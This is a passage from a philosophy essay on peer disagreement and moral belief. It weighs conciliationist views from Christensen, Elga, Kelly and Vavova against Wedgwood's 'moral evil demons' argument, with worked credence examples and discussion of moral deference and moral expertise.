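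David Christensen (2011) calls the restriction Independence. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he explains that when you assess someone's belief about a claim to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your belief. The aim is to stop people arguing "it's true, she denies it, so she is wrong and I can ignore her". If that argument were always acceptable, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts.

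Christensen's best-known example is in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people at a restaurant agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill equally. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and your friend gets $45. You have often done this together, and when you disagreed, each of you was right equally often. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

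Almost everyone agrees with him about this case, and Wedgwood can too. Your friend's record in past disagreements gives you a conditional belief that the two of you are equally likely to be right when you disagree, so you should divide your confidence between the two answers.

Another of Christensen's examples is closer to moral intuition. You and a friend can both "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, without consciously calculating. Both of you are extremely accurate but very occasionally make mistakes. A number looks prime to you but not to your friend. Christensen thinks you should lose confidence, even though the number still looks prime to you. If he is right, an impression can guide you directly without entitling you to hold firm. The example differs from moral disagreement because anyone with a computer can check which numbers are prime, and so find out how reliable each of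 you is. Thomas Kelly (2010) observes that uncontroversial track records are much easier to come by in some fields than in others. To score your sister's record on moral questions, you would have to use moral judgments, some of which she might dispute.

Elga also has a general argument against favouring yourself. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. At first you think you are both equally likely to be right when you disagree. But each time you do, you become 70 per cent confident that your friend is wrong. After a hundred disagreements, you would credit yourself with about 70 correct judgments and your friend with 30. You could then conclude that you are the better judge, although nobody has told you who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd, even if you really are the better judge.

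Elga's argument works against anyone who starts by treating both parties as equally likely to be right, then favours their own view when they disagree. Wedgwood forbids this too, because it violates conditionalization. But if you had expected from the start to be right in 70 per cent of your disagreements, comparing notes would give you no new evidence that you are better, because you already expected that score. The argument doesn't show that you need independent grounds for this expectation. Elga needs the restriction on what counts as prior to show that.

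### Replies to the conciliationists

Justin (2025) writes in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that the conciliatory view has received largely negative attention. David Enoch, one of its critics, argues that you cannot treat yourself as a "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth, because you have to assess everyone's reliability from your own point of view. Suppose you believe that eating chickens is wrong and your sister disagrees. From your point of view, she has made a mistake, and mistakes are evidence of unreliability. You count it against her because, as you see it, eating chickens is wrong, not because the belief is yours.

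Christensen had already replied to a similar argument with the example of two weather forecasters who have equally good records and are about to study the same data. Asked beforehand who is more likely to be mistaken if they disagree, each will say that, from their own point of view, both are equally likely to be. They also know that each will find their own reasoning convincing. Later one puts the chance of rain at 55 per cent and the other at 45. Each finds their own reasoning convincing, but they expected that, so it gives neither of them a reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken.

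This seems right about the forecasters. How to apply it to meat is less clear, because most people have never been able to assess moral judges without already having moral opinions of their own.

Kelly thinks that what it is reasonable to believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, which he calls the Total Evidence View. In one of his cases, the original evidence supports a confidence of 0.2 in some claim. One person correctly arrives at 0.2, while a peer misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly objects that the original evidence then makes no difference, although one of them had read it correctly. In another case, two people misread the same evidence and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, and they can hardly become rational by settling on 0.8.

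Christensen replies that conciliation is the correct response to only one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. It need not correct every earlier mistake, so someone who misread the original evidence can conciliate properly and still hold an irrational belief. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (*Episteme*, 2021) criticises replies of this kind. If people must weigh what the original evidence really supports against the disagreement, they cannot rationally believe they have followed the rule, because the disagreement gives them reason to doubt their reading of that evidence. Kelly's own view seems to face the same difficulty.

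Kelly's view gives limited help with moral evil demons. It favours whoever responded correctly to the original evidence, but in Wedgwood's cases both people reasoned well from their own intuitions. If intuitions count as evidence, each person's evidence supports that person's own view, and Kelly could let both keep some of their confidence. If intuitions don't count, it is hard to see how either person's evidence settles the question.

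Kelly also answers Elga's track-record argument. In Christensen's version of the example, you meet a stranger in a meteorology seminar who disagrees with you about one largely unrelated claim after another. It seems reasonable to conclude that the stranger is a poor meteorologist rather than give up all your opinions. Christensen accepts this conclusion but thinks you can reach it without violating Independence.

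He compares two people who disagree to two almanacs. Suppose that 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the rest are right only 1 per cent of the time. If your almanac disagrees with a stranger's about one fact, you should become much less confident of that fact. But if they disagree about seventeen facts in a row, one of them is almost certainly a bad almanac. You bought yours from a very reliable publisher, so the bad one is probably the stranger's. You can conclude this without assuming that your almanac is right about any of the seventeen facts, but you need independent grounds for trusting it more than the stranger's, and these are hard to find when the worry is about moral evil demons.

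### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

As Brian Weatherson points out, the view that you should give a peer's opinion equal weight is itself a philosophical position. Many able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its defenders should lose confidence in it.

Elga responded in his own chapter of the 2010 volume. He accepts that a conciliatory view cannot apply to disagreements about itself without giving inconsistent advice. He compares such a view to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also advises readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends a different one. Elga concludes that a conciliatory view must make an exception for itself. He doesn't think this is arbitrary, because any fundamental method of forming beliefs would become inconsistent if it recommended abandoning itself for a rival.

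This is a reasonable answer, but it requires conciliationists to hold firm on one disputed question against people they regard as peers, so they cannot say that doing so is always irrational. The exception does not extend to moral beliefs, however, because someone who becomes less sure whether eating chickens is wrong does not contradict themselves.

Steadfast views face the opposite complaint, that they are dogmatic. *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* proposes that people can keep a moral belief but show humility by doubting whether holding it is rational. Wedgwood offers a simpler answer, that you and your sister can each think the other is rational but mistaken.

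Christensen argued in 2007 that such tolerance is unstable. He imagines two doctors who have the same evidence but weigh it differently. One thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the patient needs an excruciating treatment, and the other thinks the chance is 35 per cent. In his view, the first doctor should not order the treatment while granting that the evidence supports the other opinion equally well. Wedgwood can reply that you and your sister, unlike the doctors, have different intuitions, and that each of you has responded correctly to your own. Christensen later told the interview site 3:16 AM that he had changed his mind, and now thinks that whether to concede to a peer is largely separate from whether a body of evidence allows more than one rational response.

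### Who has to show what

Independence covers how to assess a dissenter, but not how to respond when the assessment is inconclusive. Christensen distinguishes two principles. One requires you to move towards the dissenter's opinion unless you have good independent reason to think yourself better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly. The other requires you to move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the dissenter is as well informed and as likely to have reasoned correctly.

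The difference between the two principles matters when people disagree about nearly everything. Christensen imagines meeting a man in an aluminium foil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his breakfast waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything the man disputes, you have almost nothing left to show that you are the better judge, so the first principle would require you to revise most of your beliefs. Christensen therefore prefers the second, which lets you stay as confident as you were because you have no good independent reason to think that the man is your equal.

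Sidgwick's principle, as Wedgwood formulates it, belongs with the first of these. Christensen rejects that kind of principle too, so a successful attack on Sidgwick's principle would not refute Christensen's kind of conciliationism. Wedgwood also needs to reject Independence, but his litmus comparison does not by itself show that you may use the disputed intuition when you assess someone who disagrees with you.

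In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Katia Vavova (2014) uses the second principle to argue that conciliationism does not lead to general moral scepticism. She imagines three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you on every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. When you set aside what is in dispute, you still have many shared moral beliefs by which to judge Ann reliable, fewer for Beth and none for Clarisse. Ann's disagreement should therefore trouble you most.

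Nathan King objects that you cannot dismiss someone just because you don't know how your reliability compares with theirs. He thinks your belief is at least partly undermined if you cannot say that you are better placed. Vavova replies that this assumes the first principle, which would lead to scepticism about everything. That principle would require an answer to the sceptic that takes nothing for granted, and this problem arises even without an actual disagreement.

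Elga reaches a similar result by a different argument. He thinks that if two friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum set aside all questions connected with abortion, no fact remains about how reliable each considers the other. Christensen doubts this, because each would still know that the other is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to concede weakens gradually as the disagreement widens.

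All three accounts oddly imply that people whose morality is most unlike yours should trouble you least. Elga accepts that you should defer most to people who share your views on related questions. He denies that this means ignoring opponents, because you must still listen to everyone's arguments. But this implication limits what conciliationism can do about moral evil demons. An Uggle who met us would find that we disagreed about the worth of torturing Huggles and much else. On Vavova's account, the Uggle might have no good independent reason to regard us as peers, and so no duty to concede. She can fairly reply that an account of disagreement need not correct every moral error.

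Vavova and Wedgwood differ more over disagreements between people who have a lot in common. If you and your sister agree about almost everything except eating meat, Vavova would normally count that agreement as a reason to take your sister's dissent seriously. Mogensen doubts that agreement on other questions is good evidence about the disputed one. Vavova accepts that conciliationism may require agnosticism about whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified. She thinks this is reasonable because our evidence on such questions may be poor and political bias may affect our answers. Wedgwood would sometimes let people who find torture plainly wrong use that intuition to conclude that those who disagree are probably mistaken.

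## When the view tells a person to defer on a moral question

Wedgwood's view lets people keep a disputed moral belief, but it often recommends something else. In *The Moral Evil Demons*, he says that moral disagreements call for the same range of responses as any others. If you have good reason to think the other person is a better judge than you are, you should defer. If what you already believe about them leads you to regard their moral sensibility as "vicious and corrupt", you may dismiss their opinion. In cases between these two, you should lose some confidence without changing sides. He concludes that knowing about moral disagreement may "often" require people to become less sure of their moral beliefs, though "at least sometimes" each side may remain more confident in its own view than in the other's.

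Which response is right depends on your conditional beliefs. Wedgwood gives no figures, but you can calculate when you should change sides. If someone contradicts you, and you think they are equally reliable whichever answer is true, you should think their answer more likely when their reliability is higher than your confidence in your own answer. In the earlier example about police torture, a colleague who was 90 per cent reliable lowered your confidence only from 95 to about 68 per cent. If you had started at 80 per cent, your confidence would drop to about 31 per cent, and you should change sides.

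The number of dissenters matters too. If a second, equally reliable colleague also says that the police may torture suspects, and the two are no more likely than strangers to make the same mistakes, their combined disagreement should lower your confidence from 95 per cent to 19 per cent. If the second colleague is only repeating the first, your confidence should stay at 68 per cent. If the two come from the same culture, the right figure is probably somewhere in between, since a single moral evil demon could have misled them both.

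### A friend who keeps turning out to be right

Wedgwood illustrates deference with a friend who agrees with you about almost all moral questions of a certain kind. Whenever you have disagreed, she has eventually persuaded you that she was right. If you now disagree again, Wedgwood thinks it is presumably rational to treat her intuitions as more reliable than your own.

Your friend's record gives you a reason to rely on her, so deferring to her does not require fundamental trust in her. Her record also gives you a special reason to doubt your own intuition, and Wedgwood's principle about taking intuitions at face value makes an exception for such reasons. Your intuition may well persist after you adopt her belief, just as a stick in water still looks bent even though you know it is straight.

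He doesn't say how long a record you would need. One way to estimate this is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives its chance of happening next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If your friend has been right in the only disagreement so far, the chance that she is right in the next one is 2/3. If she has been right in all of eight disagreements, it is

(8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 9/10

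The number eight and the use of Laplace's rule are illustrations that do not come from Wedgwood. The rule assumes that, before the first disagreement, you thought every possible success rate equally likely. If you had begun with as much trust in yourself as eight victories over her would have earned, her eight victories would only lead you to think that each of you was equally likely to be right next time. On Wedgwood's approach, then, two people with the same history of disagreements could rationally respond to the next one differently.

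Conciliationists can agree with Wedgwood about this friend, because her record is independent of the intuition now in dispute. But you decided each time that she had been right, so the record still depends on your moral judgment, and a moral evil demon could have corrupted the record.

On Lenman's imagined planet of sincere torturers, a young Uggle might occasionally feel that some torment goes too far. Each time, an older friend talks it over with the young Uggle, who comes to agree that the torment was admirable. After eight such conversations, Laplace's rule gives the older friend a 90 per cent chance of being right about the ninth torment. The young Uggle therefore defers and rejects an accurate intuition, which could be entirely rational given internalism.

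A wise friend and a merely persuasive one can have the same record. If either would almost certainly have won you over in all eight disagreements, that record doesn't help you tell which kind of friend you have. A friend who had persuaded you six times and conceded twice would score only 7/10 on Laplace's rule, but you would know that your discussions could go either way. How she persuaded you also matters. If she pointed out a clash between two of your own beliefs, you can go back and check that the clash was real. If your intuition simply faded after months in her company, you have less reason to think you learned anything.

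### Who counts as a moral expert

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that nobody can currently identify moral experts. The public may argue about evolution or global warming, but the relevant experts largely agree, and people can rely on them. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) explains that McGrath finds nothing comparable in ethics. Moral philosophers have not converged on answers, and there is no uncontroversial "independent check" on who gets moral questions right. Good moral training might consist in studying the arguments on both sides, but McGrath thinks it equally plausible that it consists in growing up among virtuous people who seldom examine arguments. She allows that moral experts may exist, but thinks we can't tell who they are, even if we are experts ourselves.

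Someone who accepts Wedgwood's view does not have to pass this test, because the view lets you use your own moral judgment to assess other people. You can therefore dismiss a corrupt judge or recognise someone as a better judge than yourself, both of which would be hard to do without using your moral judgment.

Sherman points out that if everyone is an equally good moral judge, and you give every opinion equal weight, you have to defer to large majorities. He tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll disagreed, so he would have to become highly confident that cloning is wrong. If past generations count as well, he might have to reconsider whether slavery is wrong, since David Killoren suggests that most people in history found it acceptable. Sherman doubts Killoren's claim, but it would be uncomfortable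 for the wrongness of slavery to depend on how many people have opposed it.

In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argues that the main premise of McGrath's sceptical argument is poorly supported and probably false. In reply, McGrath concedes that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money had distorted their opponents' moral judgment, but she asks whether any current controversy is like that.

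Sherman's examples are same-sex marriage and equality between men and women. He proposes that you can claim an advantage over your opponents if most people with an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage, your opponents would probably have to admit this if they thought about it, and you can explain why they have not noticed that they lack it. One such advantage is being willing to consider that you might be wrong, since people who refuse to do so will probably never correct their mistakes. Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence that his opponents are more dogmatic than his allies, and he treats such explanations as hypotheses to test.

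You could assess the friend with the perfect record in the same way, without scoring any of her moral opinions, by checking whether she listens to people who disagree with her and whether she stands to gain from the answer. If she listens and has nothing to gain, that would be some evidence that she is wise and not merely persuasive. It would not rule out a moral evil demon, because the demon's victims can be as open-minded and disinterested as anybody else.

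In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman considers people who disagree with nearly everyone. Harvey, who lives in the north-eastern United States in the late nineteenth century, thinks there is nothing wrong with two men living as a married couple. Raskalnikov, who resembles the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, thinks that great men are exempt from ordinary morality and that he is one of them, so he may rob and kill a pawnbroker to pay for his studies. Sherman would like a rule that lets Harvey be confident and makes Raskalnikov hesitate, but he suspects he wants this only because he thinks Harvey is right. As a compromise, he proposes that both may treat their own view as a live possibility but should be no more confident in it than in the most credible alternative.

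Wedgwood's view sets no such limit on confidence. Harvey may stay more confident than Sherman allows if he has good reason to think that his neighbours are mistaking what is unfamiliar for what is wrong. Raskalnikov has an obvious special reason for doubt because he wants the money, but Harvey also has a personal interest in his answer. Wedgwood's view may therefore allow both of them to hold firm, depending on what else they believe.

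Wedgwood's argument is about belief, so a person can accept it and still act cautiously when they think their moral view is only probably true. Raskolnikov, for example, could be 70 per cent sure that he may kill the pawnbroker and still not do it, because he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it would be murder with no excuse.

### Whether morality needs its own rule

Mark Kalderon claims in *Moral Fictionalism* (2005) that people are unusually intransigent about morality. If so, Wedgwood says, either most people are irrationally overconfident in their moral beliefs, or moral belief has a special epistemology. He avoids this choice by doubting Kalderon's claim, since people are just as stubborn in some disputes outside morality. He says this is because the uncontroversial facts often don't settle the disputed questions, so people's answers also depend on their other beliefs and on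 what seems plausible to them.

This shows that stubbornness also occurs outside morality, but not that it is equally common there, which neither philosopher measures. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, discuss the thesis that moral judgments allow unusual steadfastness, and observe that nothing similar seems to hold for politeness. Wedgwood could explain that contrast without a special rule. A visitor who learns that local people consider it rude to refuse a second helping has excellent reason to think they know their own customs. People seldom have such good reason to think somebody else knows better than they do whether eating meat is wrong.

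Alison Hills gives a different reason for not deferring. She thinks morality requires understanding as well as true belief. Someone with moral understanding grasps why an act is wrong and can apply the reason to new cases. Being told the answer does not normally provide that understanding. If you stop eating chickens only because your friend says it is wrong, you may be doing the right thing, but you could not explain why or work out whether to eat fish.

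That is a good reason to ask your friend to explain herself, but not to think she is wrong. If you have to decide tonight, and you think there is a 90 per cent chance that she is right, your lack of understanding is hardly a reason to act on your own opinion instead. Hills's point is therefore compatible with Wedgwood's account of belief, though it explains why deferring can seem a poor substitute for working out the answer.

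*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* tries to explain the same unease without appealing to any special feature of morality. It proposes that moral deference seems suspicious because it is like deferring to a peer, which would be suspicious on any subject. This fits Wedgwood's view, since a friend with a much better record than yours is not your peer. But if this were the whole explanation, the unease should disappear once you were convinced of her record. Some of it would probably remain for many people, and Hills can explain why.

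Karen Jones defended moral deference in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999). Her main example is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. The women he lives with are better at it, and Jones thinks he can learn from them that someone's behaviour is sexist before he can see it himself. Wedgwood says he need not disagree with her central claims. Peter has evidence that the women are more reliable, just as you have evidence about your friend. However, Peter already shares the women's basic values and needs help applying them. It would be harder to justify deferring to someone whose basic values he rejected.

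According to Phillips's (2020) review, McGrath's later book *Moral Knowledge* (2019) adopts the working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge, or fail to acquire it, in all the same ways as empirical knowledge. On that hypothesis, there would be no need for a special rule against moral deference, though it might still be difficult to find someone worth deferring to.

Robert Pasnau suggests that conciliationists may be right about what is rational, but that trusting oneself is valuable in itself, and that this value can affect what a person ought to believe all things considered. You might therefore have good reason to keep a belief even though, on the evidence alone, you should suspend judgment. Wedgwood makes the stronger claim that keeping the belief can itself be rational. He could fall back on Pasnau's proposal if the argument from direct guidance failed, but the proposal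 has an awkward consequence. If self-trust is valuable in itself, it is presumably valuable for Raskalnikov too, and it gives you some reason to resist even the friend who has been right eight times.

### Wedgwood's later papers

Wedgwood returned to the subject in *Moral Disagreement among Philosophers* (2014). According to Machuca's (2015) review of *Challenges to Moral and Religious Belief*, Wedgwood argues that perfectly rational philosophers would not be fully confident in any specific theory of the fundamental principles of morality. They could still know many moral truths that are less fundamental, because philosophers widely agree about those.

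This fits the 2010 chapter, which allowed people to stay more confident in their own view than in its rivals without being certain of it. But the 2014 paper defends moral knowledge by pointing to agreement, so it does little to support anyone who holds firm when others disagree. The dispute about meat is also an awkward case for the paper, because philosophers disagree about whether one may eat a chicken, even though that question is less fundamental than which moral theory is true.

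In *Moral Disagreement and Inexcusable Irrationality* (2019), Wedgwood explored a far more severe position, on which ultimate moral principles are a priori truths and it is irrational to give any credence to a claim that is incompatible with them. This irrationality is in a sense inexcusable if the person could have avoided it. So, if relativism is false, at least one party to any disagreement about ultimate principles is inexcusably irrational. Wedgwood argued only that this is more plausible than it first appears.

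Wedgwood's 2019 position conflicts with his 2010 assumption that two equally rational people could arrive at different fundamental principles. If those principles are ultimate, it implies that at least one of the two people is irrational. It also removes the tolerance he had offered, since people who are sure they have found an ultimate principle could no longer regard those who reject it as rational but mistaken.

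The two positions are closer than this suggests. The 2010 probabilistic framework already required rational people to be certain of simple logical truths, whatever their upbringing, and the 2019 position extends that requirement to ultimate moral principles. The extension need not violate internalism, because the same certainty would be rational for everyone, whatever their mental states.

The 2019 position is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper. If perfectly rational people give no credence to anything incompatible with the ultimate principles, they are fully confident in those principles. But in 2014 Wedgwood said that they would not be fully confident in any theory of the fundamental principles. The two positions are inconsistent unless "ultimate" principles can be distinguished from "fundamental" ones.

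On the 2019 position, the friend with the perfect record could no longer help with ultimate principles. Neither standard nor Jeffrey conditionalization ever lowers a probability of 1. If you were certain of the true principle, as rationality would require, her record could not make it rational for you to doubt it. If you had the principle wrong, you would already be irrational before she said anything.
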